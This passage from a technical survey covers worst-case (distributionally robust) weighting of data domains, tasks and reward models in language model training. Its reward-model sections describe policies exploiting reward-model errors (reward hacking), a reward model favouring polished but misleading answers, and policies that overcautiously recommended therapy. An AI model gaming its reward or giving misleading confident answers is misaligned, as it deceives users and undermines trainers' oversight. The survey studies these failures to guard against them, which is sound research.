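The 512 small runs together take about 2% of the compute of one training run with a 1-billion-parameter model, and they can all run at the same time. The method relies on mixtures keeping the same ranking as the model and the amount of data grow. In a test on 64 models with 1 billion parameters and 25 times as much data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97.

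Data mixing laws, which Ye and colleagues proposed in 2024, assume a formula instead of leaving the shape to decision trees. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the predicted loss on domain $i$ is

$$L_i(p) = c_i + b_i \exp\Big(-\sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j\Big).$$

Here $c_i$ is the part of the loss on domain $i$ that no mixture can remove. If $A_{ij}$ is 2, adding 10 percentage points of domain $j$ cuts the rest of the loss on domain $i$ by 18%, before counting the effect of the text it displaces. Fitting the parameters requires at least one more training run than there are domains.

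Either approach could in principle aim at the worst case, by predicting the loss on every domain, subtracting a reference loss and minimising the largest difference. In practice, they minimise an average loss or whichever loss correlates with good results on tasks. One reason may be that the largest of 22 uncertain predictions is often just the one with the largest error. DoReMi guards against the worst case because it uses no information about later tasks, but there is less need for this when researchers have dozens of trained models and can check which loss correlates with good results. Liu and colleagues did this with their 64 larger models. The best guide to task accuracy was the loss on Pile-CC, which tracked accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, almost perfectly. They had expected it to be the loss on Wikipedia. They then used the regression to find the mixture that would minimise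 the loss on Pile-CC, and the result was 87% Pile-CC.

The assumption of a stable ranking can fail. Yuan and colleagues give examples where the order of domains reversed with ten times as much data. In a hard case that mixed only GitHub code and Enron emails, a 1B model trained on RegMix's weights averaged 33.2% on thirteen tasks, compared with 38.2% for DoReMi's weights and 37.7% for weights set by hand.

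DoReMi also did well against RegMix in a test on web text alone. Min, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, divided a cleaned web corpus into groups in six different ways, by topic, by format or by automatic clustering, and trained 1.1B models on the mixtures that each method chose. The average accuracies over three types of task (in per cent) were:

| How the web text was grouped | DoReMi | RegMix |
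|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clustering (k-means) | 39.9 | 40.7 |
| Clustering by angle (spherical k-means) | 42.8 | 40.6 |
| Hand-made hierarchy of subjects | 40.3 | 39.6 |
| Topic labels | 42.8 | 40.1 |
| Format labels | 42.8 | 40.8 |
| GEM, clustering that favours groups of similar size | 44.0 | 41.5 |

DoReMi won on five of the six groupings. The choice of grouping changed its result by 4 points, more than the choice between the two methods did on any grouping. Min and colleagues report no model trained on equal weights, so we can't tell from the table whether DoReMi improved on equal weighting. A third method, which gives more weight to groups that raised task scores in preliminary trials, beat DoReMi on four groupings and was within 0.2 points of it on the other two.

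Results for fine-tuning data are similarly mixed. In *CAUSALMIX*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mixed instruction data from five domains, including coding, mathematics and safety, for a model with half a billion parameters. DoReMi's mixture had a higher average score than equal weights with 100,000 examples (29.7 against 27.0), but not with 400,000 (30.3 against 30.5).

### Web text or the worst case?

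Since DoReMi's mixture for The Pile was mostly web pages, a simpler explanation for its higher accuracy is that web text is good for the usual benchmarks, however one arrives at it. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a 1B model on Pile-CC and nothing else, and Yuan and colleagues later did the same with six times as many tokens. Average accuracies (in per cent) were:

| Test | Default weights | Pile-CC only | DoReMi weights | RegMix weights |
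|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 14 tasks, up to five worked examples | 45.1 | 46.8 | 46.8 | 47.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, 9 tasks, no examples, mean of five runs | 39.5 | 41.2 | 41.1 | 41.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 13 tasks, no examples | 45.8 | 47.8 | 47.9 | 48.2 |

In all three rows, Pile-CC alone gives essentially all of DoReMi's gain. The two columns differ by at most 0.1 points, and the standard deviation is 0.3 in the middle row, the only one with repeated runs. RegMix did slightly better than either, as one might expect from a method that targets web text and adds a little data from other domains. The final weights from Online Data Mixing, none above 9%, scored 45.0 in the first test, no better than the default, even though they had given lower perplexity.

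Liu and colleagues reused DoReMi's published weights, but only for 17 of the 22 domains, because copyright problems had made the other five unavailable. Those five held about 18% of DoReMi's mixture, and rescaling the rest raised Pile-CC from 61% to 74%. The tokenizer was also different. Yuan and colleagues describe searching with small proxy models, but the weights they quote for DoReMi (0.61 for Pile-CC and 0.07 for Wikipedia) match the published ones, so they may have reused them too. In both cases, a new search might have given better results.

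The results from Xie and colleagues suggest the same, however. Web text made up 24% of the default mixture, 45% of the 1B proxy's mixture and 71% of the 280M proxy's, and the 8B model's accuracy rose with that share, though three mixtures are too few to prove much.

So most of DoReMi's gain on benchmarks probably came from more web text. The search deserves some credit for finding this without using any task data, when The Pile's creators had favoured academic writing. But it isn't clear that the worst-case objective was responsible, since trying to lower the average loss leads to the same updates.

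The better argument for the worst-case objective is that it helps a model predict many kinds of text. The tasks in the table mostly test common sense, reading and general knowledge, and none involves writing a program. A model trained only on web pages would surely predict code and patents worse than one trained on a broad mixture. The evidence for this argument comes from the new searches, where DoReMi lowered average perplexity on The Pile and, after a long search, the worst perplexity on SlimPajama. Even the SlimPajama result may come partly from training on more general text, because that model improved on books, Wikipedia and the two web domains but got worse on ArXiv, GitHub and StackExchange.

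## Worst-case weighting during training, 2023 to 2026

DoReMi fixes the mixture before the main run begins. However, its weights come from a small proxy model, and the domain that lags furthest behind can change during a long run. Later methods adjust the weights while the final model trains, which also removes the need for a proxy run. Some of them also define groups as benchmark tasks, teacher models or levels of difficulty instead of domains of training text.

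### A target loss for each domain

In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) pruned Meta's LLaMA 2 model from 7 billion parameters to 1.3 or 2.7 billion by removing layers and other parts, then trained the smaller models on another 50 billion tokens. Pruning damages a model more in some domains than in others. After further training on the original proportions of RedPajama, a public corpus with seven domains, the 1.3B model was better than expected on GitHub code and much worse than expected on the web pages in C4.

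The expected losses came from a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of a model. Xia and colleagues fitted one to the LLaMA 2 models for each domain and calculated the loss $\ell_i^{\text{ref}}$ that a 1.3B model would reach if trained from scratch. Their method, dynamic batch loading, uses these losses as targets. At regular intervals it measures the current loss $\ell_i$ on 2 million held-out tokens from each domain and updates the domain weights:

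$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i \exp(\Delta_i)}{\sum_j w_j \exp(\Delta_j)}, \qquad \Delta_i = \max(\ell_i - \ell_i^{\text{ref}},\, 0).$$

The rule comes from DoReMi, with two changes that avoid weaknesses in the original. The new version clips negative values only after averaging over the held-out text, and it samples text according to the weights instead of multiplying the losses by them.

With dynamic batch loading, the gap between loss and target was nearly the same in all seven domains, so the method helped the domains that were furthest behind. C4 supplied 49.2% of the text instead of 15.0%. Accuracy on downstream tasks also rose, though that comparison uses averages. Using the unpruned 7B model's losses as targets worked slightly less well, especially for mathematics and code.

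Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *DRPruning*, replaced the fixed targets with a forecast of the model's final loss in each domain, refitted after every evaluation. They also kept the weights close to a base mixture that moved slowly towards the lagging domains. In their 1.3B run, Wikipedia gained the most text, rising from 4.5% to 18.4% of the mixture, and its loss ended 0.123 nats lower than with fixed proportions. No other domain's loss changed by more than 0.03 nats. The full method's average score on 15 tasks was 0.95 points above that of fixed proportions. A simpler DRO scheduler on the same pruned model gave most of the extra text to C4 and scored 0.26 points below fixed proportions. The full method also beat a rerun of Sheared LLaMA on the same data, by 0.8 points at 1.3B and 0.9 at 2.7B. Which domain counts as lagging evidently depends a good deal on the target, and a poor target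 can make the result worse than no adjustment.

### When one fixed mixture is enough

In theory, nobody needs to keep moving the weights. Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, prove that if a model can represent every bounded function, ordinary training on one particular mixture solves the group DRO problem. This doesn't contradict the counterexample by Sagawa and colleagues, which relied on a loss that wasn't convex in the parameters. Averaging the predictions of two networks never gives a loss above the average of their two losses, provided the loss is convex in the prediction. The problem is therefore convex over functions even when it isn't convex over parameters, and the order of the minimum and the maximum doesn't matter:

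$$\min_f \max_{\lambda \in \Delta_m} \sum_g \lambda_g L_g(f) \;=\; \max_{\lambda \in \Delta_m} \min_f \sum_g \lambda_g L_g(f).$$

The inner minimum on the right is the loss of the best possible predictor for the mixture $\lambda$, so the mixture to train on is the one where this loss is highest. For next-token loss, this is the mixture with the highest entropy, which is easy to find because entropy is concave in the weights.

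The theorem requires a finite number of groups and a loss that is bounded and convex in the prediction. Next-token loss meets the second requirement if the model gives every token at least some fixed minimum probability. Training must also find the best possible predictor for the chosen mixture.

The theorem is about raw loss, which causes a familiar problem. Suppose one group is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and the other is a fair coin, and the model can't tell which coin it is predicting. The hardest mixture consists entirely of the fair coin. A model trained on it gives heads a probability of 50% and has a loss of 0.693 nats on both coins, although a specialised model would reach 0.325 on the biased one. The proof still holds if each coin's entropy is subtracted from its loss, because the entropies are constants. The best mixture is then 54% biased coin and 46% fair coin, and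 the excess loss is 0.10 nats on each.

The biggest obstacle to applying the theorem to pretraining is that it requires a perfect fit. If training always reached the best predictor, the choice of mixture would hardly matter for long documents, because having to infer the domain adds so little loss per token. The mixture matters because text, capacity and training time are limited, and the theorem doesn't account for those limits.

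To find the mixture, Thudi and Maddison train one model per group, which takes about as much compute in total as training one model on all the data. They combine the models' predictions using trial weights and adjust the weights to raise the combined loss. They then either train a new model on the resulting mixture or use the weighted combination of models.

The MixMax experiments directly measured performance on the worst group. On short sequences from three random processes with four symbols each, the MixMax mixture had a lower worst-group loss than the mixtures from DoReMi, group DRO and equal weighting, and its advantage grew as the processes became less alike. With boosted decision trees on tables of incomes and facial attributes, MixMax did at least as well as balancing the groups in every setting and improved worst-group accuracy by up to 3.2 points. The experiments did not test natural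 language. If the groups have different inputs, the method also has to estimate how common each input is in each group, which takes a lot of data when the inputs are complex.

### GRAPE: separate weights for sources and targets

DoReMi's groups are the domains of the training text, but developers often care more about something else, such as benchmark tasks or languages missing from their corpus. *GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) therefore adds task weights $z_1,\dots,z_N$ to the usual domain weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$. The task weights also sum to one, and they determine how much each target task counts when the algorithm chooses the domain weights. GRAPE doesn't train the model on the target tasks, but it uses examples from them to set the weights.

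A task gains weight when it improves slowly. If $l_n(\theta_t)$ is the loss on task $n$ at step $t$, its rate of improvement is

$$r_n = \frac{l_n(\theta_t) - l_n(\theta_{t+1})}{l_n(\theta_t)}.$$

A fall from 4.00 to 3.96 is a rate of 1%, and a fall from 2.00 to 1.97 is a rate of 1.5%. The first task would gain weight relative to the second, even though its loss fell by more. The objective is to choose domain weights that maximise the lowest rate:

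$$\max_{\alpha} \min_{z} \sum_n z_n r_n.$$

GRAPE estimates the rates from gradients. Let $g_k$ be the gradient on text from domain $k$ and $d = \sum_k \alpha_k g_k$ the gradient of the whole mixture. For a small learning rate $\gamma$, the rate of improvement is about $\gamma \langle \nabla \log l_n, d \rangle$, where $\nabla \log l_n$ is the task's gradient divided by its loss. Every 100 steps, GRAPE updates both sets of weights and rescales each to sum to one:

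$$z_n \propto z_n \exp\Big(-\frac{\gamma}{\mu_z}\langle \nabla \log l_n,\, d\rangle\Big), \qquad \alpha_k \propto \alpha_k \exp\Big(\frac{\gamma}{\mu_\alpha}\sum_n z_n \langle \nabla \log l_n,\, g_k\rangle\Big).$$

The constants $\mu_z$ and $\mu_\alpha$ control how quickly the weights change. The left-hand rule gives more weight to tasks that the current mixture helps least. The right-hand rule gives more weight to domains whose text helps those tasks. With seven domains and six tasks, the updates add about 15% to the gradient computations and 25% to memory use.

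GRAPE needs no reference model, so it takes less compute than methods based on excess loss, but the rate of improvement is near zero both for a task on which the model is stuck and for one it has finished learning. For example, a task with an irreducible loss of 2.90 and a current loss of 2.91 has a rate near zero, so its weight grows. Training on any domain can barely lower that task's loss, so if it takes most of the task weight, the domain weights will hardly move and the other tasks will have little influence on them. The convergence proof doesn't resolve this problem, because it requires convexity and treats the task with the highest loss as the one that gains weight, whereas the algorithm gives more weight to the slowest-improving task.

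Fan and colleagues trained models of 0.7 billion parameters on 7.8 billion tokens from ClimbLab, a corpus divided into 20 topics. They gave each model five worked examples per question and measured accuracy (in per cent) on the six target tasks:

| Task | Equal weights | DoGE | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 28.07 | 29.61 | 28.92 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 52.99 | 57.58 | 55.60 |
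| LogiQA (logic) | 28.57 | 25.96 | 28.58 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 62.73 | 61.70 | 65.56 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 84.00 | 86.40 | 84.50 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 32.33 | 31.05 | 34.19 |
| Average | 48.11 | 48.72 | 49.56 |

In this comparison, DoGE also adjusts the domain weights during training but keeps the task weights equal, so most of the 0.84-point difference probably comes from GRAPE's worst-case task weighting. DoGE did worse than equal weights on three tasks and GRAPE on none, although GRAPE's gain on LogiQA was only 0.01 points. The lowest scores in the table are weak evidence of worst-case performance, because guessing would get about 25% on LogiQA and ARC-Challenge.

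Better evidence on the worst case comes from smaller runs, with 125-million-parameter models and 0.66 billion tokens of SlimPajama. Across twelve sets of two to eight target tasks, the loss on the worst task was always lower with GRAPE than with DoGE, by 0.22 to 1.19 nats. RegMix came closer to GRAPE, with a worst loss of 4.55 against 4.52 on one set of eight tasks. GRAPE's average loss on that set was clearly lower, at 3.95 against 4.11, but the whole difference came from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Both methods averaged 4.14 on the other seven tasks.

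In the multilingual experiment, the training text was Wikipedia in English, French, German, Spanish, Russian and Italian, and the targets were eight other languages. GRAPE had a lower loss on all eight than either DoGE or equal weighting. RegMix improved Catalan, Portuguese, Ukrainian and Polish at the expense of Dutch and Danish. Some of GRAPE's changes to the mixture make linguistic sense, such as raising the shares of Russian and Italian while Ukrainian and Romanian had high task weights. Turkish, which has no close relative among the six source languages, kept a high task weight, and GRAPE raised the shares of German and French for it.

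Fan and colleagues also tried two other measures of progress, the absolute fall in loss and the fall divided by a moving average of past losses. They argue that the absolute fall favours easy tasks and that the moving average reacts too slowly. By their count, the original measure gave the lowest average loss on seven of the twelve task sets. For the worst task's loss, the original measure was best on five sets and tied on one, the absolute fall was best on four, and the moving average was best on two. The original measure and the absolute fall never differed by more than 0.08 nats on the worst task, so dividing by the loss seems to matter less than their argument implies.

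GRAPE's behavior at larger model sizes is uncertain. The 125M model spread its task weights over several tasks, while the 0.7B model put most of the weight on a single hard task late in training.

### Distillation from several teachers

A noisy measure of progress can cause a worst-case method to pick the wrong group as the worst. Chen, Lin and colleagues studied this problem in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (November 2026). A student model with 3 billion parameters generates its own answers, and a specialised teacher for mathematics, code or instruction following scores every token. The loss for a domain is the KL divergence between the student's and that teacher's predictions, and the scheduler divides the training between the three teachers.

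Ordinary group DRO failed in three ways:

- It reacted to noise. The apparent worst domain changed 52 times in 145 steps. Leaving out a few abnormal spikes, the gap between the worst two domains was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise in 54% of the steps.
- It never forgot a spike. When the loss on code briefly rose to about 30 times its usual level, the weight of code went from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until the end, because each update multiplies the previous weights.
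- It protected the wrong domain. The teachers' losses have different natural scales, and with raw losses the whole budget eventually went to code. Instruction following had slipped furthest from its own best level and received almost nothing.

The new scheduler recomputes a base mixture $p$ at every update, favouring domains that still have a large gap to their teacher and are closing it quickly. When differences in progress are no larger than the noise, it keeps $p$ close to equal weights. It limits each new loss to a range around the recent median, which stops a spike from dominating. Finally, it defines the worst case as the largest rise above a domain's own best loss so far, $\ell_d^*$:

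$$q_d \propto p_d \exp(\eta h_d), \qquad h_d = \log\frac{\ell_d}{\ell_d^*},$$

with a cap on $h_d$ and a minimum share for every domain.

The study reports scores for each benchmark and a mean over the three domains, but no worst-domain score. Readers can calculate one by comparing the student with the specialised teachers, the same kind of standard used in minimax regret. The table gives the student's average lead over the teacher in each domain, in points. Open-MOPD and D3-MOPD are earlier methods that track each domain's progress.

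| Method | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixture | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.3 |
| Ordinary group DRO | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Open-MOPD | +0.3 | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| D3-MOPD | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| New scheduler | +2.1 | +0.9 | +0.9 |

The new scheduler has the highest worst-domain score, by 0.9 points, but the worst-case step may have contributed little to this. In single runs without that step, the mean score over the three domains changed by at most 0.02 points, and the smallest lead was 0.8. Removing the noise rule lowered the mean by 0.6 points, and removing the limit on spikes lowered it by 0.3. Most of the gain over ordinary group DRO therefore seems to come from a better base mixture and better handling of noise.

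In another test, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the code teacher's scores from step 30. D3-MOPD cut code to 18% of the prompts, while the new scheduler kept it at about 33% and ended with a lower loss on both code and mathematics.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers now train models to reason by having them attempt problems with checkable answers. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which "group" means a set of answers to the same prompt. The model writes several answers, and each receives a reward $R_i$. The training signal for an answer is its advantage,

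$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Task GRPO* that group DRO can't rely on the GRPO loss to identify the worst task, because the loss can be zero both on a task the model has mastered and on one where it always fails. They therefore base the task weights on rewards. Even with these weights, the strict worst-case objective put nearly all the weight on whichever task was currently worst and almost ignored Countdown, a number puzzle, after the early steps. To fix this, they score each task by $I_k + \lambda J_k$, where $J_k$ is its average reward (less a penalty for drifting from the starting model) and $I_k$ is its latest improvement on the GRPO objective. Tasks that score below the weighted average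 gain weight. A large $\lambda$ brings back the strict worst-case objective.

Some prompts give no gradient, so a task's share of the useful prompts can also differ from its weight. If two tasks supply 100 prompts each, but 20 of the first task's and 80 of the second's give no gradient, the second task supplies only a fifth of the useful prompts. A sampler corrects for this by making each task's share of the useful prompts match its weight.

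Ramesh and colleagues both optimise and report accuracy on the worst task. In experiments with three and nine tasks, on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, their method achieved worst-task accuracy 16 to 28 points higher than GRPO and 6 points higher than DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards prompts that give no training signal. Average accuracy stayed competitive. The smaller lead over DAPO suggests that much of the gain over GRPO comes from avoiding these prompts, although DAPO also differs from GRPO in other ways.

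Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, instead group prompts by how often the model currently solves them. Their first method smooths the loss of each difficulty group over time, takes the exponential, and uses the result to scale the advantages. The second changes the number of answers the model writes per prompt, within a fixed average of four. In theory, the best number is proportional to the square root of the variance of a group's gradients, so a group with four times the variance should get twice as many answers. The table gives the percentage of mathematics and science problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts:

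| Model | GRPO | Reweighted prompts | Reallocated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

These gains of 5 to 7 points are averages, and it is doubtful that the reweighting targets the worst case at all. When the model learns to solve a prompt, the prompt moves to an easier group, so the hardest group always consists of prompts the model usually fails. The weights also depend on the GRPO loss, which is a poor measure of how often the model fails. Early in training, the weights favoured prompts that the model could already solve some of the time. This is probably a good way to choose training problems, but it is closer to a curriculum than to a guarantee for a fixed group.

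Panaganti and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy only in a small study on MATH, a set of competition problems. It was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with group DRO on classes of problems, and 39.6% with their reweighting method, so ordinary group DRO achieved about two thirds of their method's improvement over GRPO.

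## Reward models built for the worst case, 2022 to 2026

A reward model with a low average loss can still be badly wrong about a few kinds of comparison. These errors matter a lot during reinforcement learning, because the policy learns to produce whatever scores highly, including any answers the reward model overrates.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward model that picked the better answer in 86% of a set of test comparisons. In the few cases where it was confidently wrong, it chose a polished but misleading answer over one that admitted ignorance. For example, it strongly preferred a detailed, inaccurate account of how US presidential elections work to an answer that said "I don't know".

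To see how far a policy exploits such errors, they split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and scored the policy's answers with both. The two sets of scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first reward model gave higher scores than the second. Smaller reward models were easier to exploit. The test may understate the problem, because the two reward models can share errors.

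Researchers have tried two remedies. One gives more weight in training to the comparisons or prompts where the model does worst. The other trains several reward models and has the policy maximise the lowest of their scores.

### A fixed weight on harmlessness

Bai and colleagues collected two kinds of comparison. In one, people asked the model for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke it and marked the more harmful answer. A reward model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful reply to a request for a plan to rob a bank is also the most harmful.

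They had more helpfulness data than harmlessness data, so they tried a weighted loss,

$$L = L_{\text{helpful}} + \lambda L_{\text{harmless}},$$

with $\lambda$ set to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The larger model seems to have had enough capacity to learn both kinds of judgement, so the weights mattered less.

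Later papers sometimes list this experiment under robust reward learning, but it isn't a worst-case method. The researchers chose $\lambda$ by hand and kept it fixed throughout training, whereas group DRO would have raised the weight of whichever loss was higher. (Bai and colleagues do suggest in a footnote that penalising bad behaviour more strongly might improve the worst outputs.)

A balanced reward model doesn't guarantee a balanced policy. At an earlier stage of their project, Bai and colleagues trained many policies that recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

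*Safe RLHF* (2023) adjusts the weight between helpfulness and harm during reinforcement learning. It uses a separate model for each, and lowers the weight on harm once the policy's average harm is within a set limit. In a comparison with seven fixed weights, very high and very low ones over-optimised one aim at the expense of the other, and even moderate ones did less well than the adjustable weight. With this constraint, unlike with a worst-case objective, developers decide how much harm is acceptable, so they don't need to compare a unit of harm with a unit of helpfulness.

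### Group invariant learning

Helpfulness and harmlessness are groups that the researchers knew in advance. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, tried to do without group labels. Their method leaves the reward model unchanged and trains the policy to perform about equally well on easy and hard data.

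The method adds a small classifier to the critic, the network that predicts future reward during reinforcement learning. The classifier sorts the policy's answers into groups, usually two, and tries to make the groups' average returns $R_g$ as different as possible. The policy is trained to raise its average return while keeping the groups close together:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, \mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_M).$$

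Training alternates between updating the classifier to maximize the gap and updating the policy to reduce it. The method also adapts the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. It applies a stronger penalty to answers that probably belong to the high-return group, to prevent reward hacking, and a weaker one to the rest, so that the policy can explore more.

A variance penalty differs slightly from a worst-case objective, because lowering the better group's return also reduces the variance. With two groups of equal size, lowering that return improves the penalized objective once the gap between the groups' returns exceeds $1/\beta$. At the value Zheng and colleagues used, $\beta = 0.01$, the gap would have to exceed 100, but at $\beta = 1$ it only has to exceed 1. This may be why the policy trained with $\beta = 1$ lost more often than it won against standard training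 on two of their three tests.

Their standard method was PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, with a fixed KL penalty. All the policies started from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those from PPO, and the table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

| Method | Harmful requests | Requests for help | Summaries |
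|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | +14.5 | +22.8 | +16.4 |
| Variance penalty only | +6.7 | +15.4 | +8.4 |
| Adaptive KL penalty only | +1.0 | +3.9 | +4.9 |
| Group DRO on the inferred groups | +9.3 | +7.3 | +3.1 |
| Just Train Twice, adapted | +12.0 | +12.8 | +4.7 |

The full method beat PPO on all three tests, and human judges agreed. Its lead over DPO was smaller, and GPT-4 rated the two methods as equal on harmful requests.

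The comparison with group DRO is less clear. The full method did better on every test, but it also had the adaptive KL penalty. If the group DRO runs used a fixed penalty, they should be compared with the second row of the table, and group DRO beats that row on harmful requests. The adapted version of *Just Train Twice* also gave an odd result. It added the worst group's return to the objective with a coefficient of only 0.01, yet it beat PPO by 12 points on two of the tests. Such a small change shouldn't have such a large effect, so some of these differences may come from other features of the runs or from chance.

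Zheng and colleagues show that the gap between the two groups narrowed during training, but their final results are overall win rates, so we don't know how much the worse group's win rate improved. We also don't know what the groups were. Preference comparisons don't put the rewards for different prompts on a common scale, so a group can have a low average return just because the reward model gives low scores to every answer to its prompts, even though the policy may not be serving that group badly.

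### Reward training for shifted prompts

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, applied worst-case training to the reward model so that it would stay accurate when later prompts differ from those in the training data. Their uncertainty set contains every distribution within a total variation distance $\rho$ of the training data, and doesn't use groups. Total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

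In practice the algorithm finds the worst case within each batch. If $\ell_i$ is the reward-model loss on comparison $i$ in a batch of $n$, it solves

$$\max_{q \in \Delta_n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big| q_i - \frac1n \Big| \le \rho,$$

and then takes a gradient step with those weights. The solution is simple. It takes a share $\rho$ of the weight from the comparisons with the lowest losses and gives all of it to the one with the highest. In a batch of 16 with $\rho = 0.2$, the three easiest comparisons get no weight, the fourth loses a fifth of its weight, and the hardest counts 4.2 times as much as usual. With $\rho = 1$ the model learns only from the hardest comparison in each batch.

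This can single out mislabelled comparisons, just as the sentence-level CVaR that Oren and colleagues rejected in 2019 could single out bad data.

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that asks which of two answers is better. These are the accuracies (in per cent) for models built on Gemma 2B, averaged over five runs:

| | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
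|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| $\rho = 0.1$ | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| $\rho = 0.2$ | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| $\rho = 0.4$ | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| $\rho = 1.0$ | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

The best setting, $\rho = 0.2$, raised the average score by 0.6 points, which is within the noise. The reasoning score rose by 4.6 points, about twice the standard error of the difference. In a single run that Mandal and colleagues report in detail, nearly all of the gain in reasoning came from one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 48% to 62%. The average over six sets of programming problems rose by a point. They say it isn't clear why robust training should help with reasoning.

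Accuracy on hard chat, already the model's worst category, fell by 2.5 points. The drop is more than three times the standard error and is the change least likely to be due to chance. This is discouraging for a method designed for the worst case, but it isn't a contradiction, because the objective protects against reweightings of the training data and doesn't use the benchmark's categories. Accuracy on hard chat also fell for a 7-billion-parameter model built on Mistral, from 61.4% to 56.1% at $\rho = 0.2$, and the average fell from 79.3% to 78.8%.

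The 2B reward model's accuracy changed little on two other test sets that were also unlike the training data. At $\rho = 0.2$ it went from 83.3% to 82.4% on one and from 72.7% to 72.9% on the other. When Mandal and colleagues also made the reinforcement learning step robust, the 2B policy beat standard training on these sets by 1.2 and 1.7 points at $\rho = 0.1$ but did slightly worse at $\rho = 0.2$. The robust 7B policy beat standard training by 15 and 26 points at $\rho = 0.1$, but this compared it with a run that had gone wrong. The standard 7B policy had scored only 42% and 31% on these two-way choices, where guessing would be expected to score 50%.

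Robust training may therefore help a little under mild shifts, and a large uncertainty set clearly does harm. For wrong labels the opposite approach may be better. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, describe a method called R3M, which treats corrupted labels as rare outliers so that they distort the reward model less. Worst-case weighting would emphasise many of the same comparisons. (Sahu and Wells's own method makes the policy step robust instead of the reward model, as do the robust forms of DPO.)

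### The lowest score in an ensemble

An ensemble of reward models offers a different kind of protection. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained $k$ reward models and scored each answer by the lowest of their rewards:

$$r_{\min}(x,y) = \min_{i} r_i(x,y).$$

Worst-case optimisation scores each answer by the lowest reward that any of several reward models gives it. An answer that exploits a flaw in one model will probably not get an inflated score from all the others. As long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the answer's true reward, the minimum doesn't either.

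Suppose three reward models score two answers to the same question. Answer A is correct, while answer B is wrong but contains a phrase that the third model overrates.

| | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Answer B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Maximising the mean favours B, while maximising the minimum favours A. Coste and colleagues also tried a softer rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance between scorers from the mean. With a multiple of 0.5, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.20.

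The minimum of several scorers underestimates the true reward even when each scorer is right on average. With five scorers whose errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the minimum is on average $1.16s$ below the true reward. Using the minimum therefore penalizes answers on which the scorers disagree, including good answers of a kind that is rare in the training data.

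Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. It compared answers to 46,000 prompts, and they trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on the resulting labels. In some runs they also flipped a quarter of the labels at random, because people agree on only about 60 to 75% of such comparisons.

The first experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one, with $n$ up to 12,500. With a single reward model, true quality eventually fell as $n$ grew. Using the ensemble's minimum score prevented this fall even with flipped labels, while using the mean score failed to prevent it when labels were flipped. Final quality with the ensembles was up to about 30% higher than with single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. In reinforcement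 learning, the minimum reduced the fall in quality, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance. The variance rule did about as well as the minimum throughout.

### Errors that all the scorers share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more cautious conclusion using real human comparisons. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, and turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on data like their training data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

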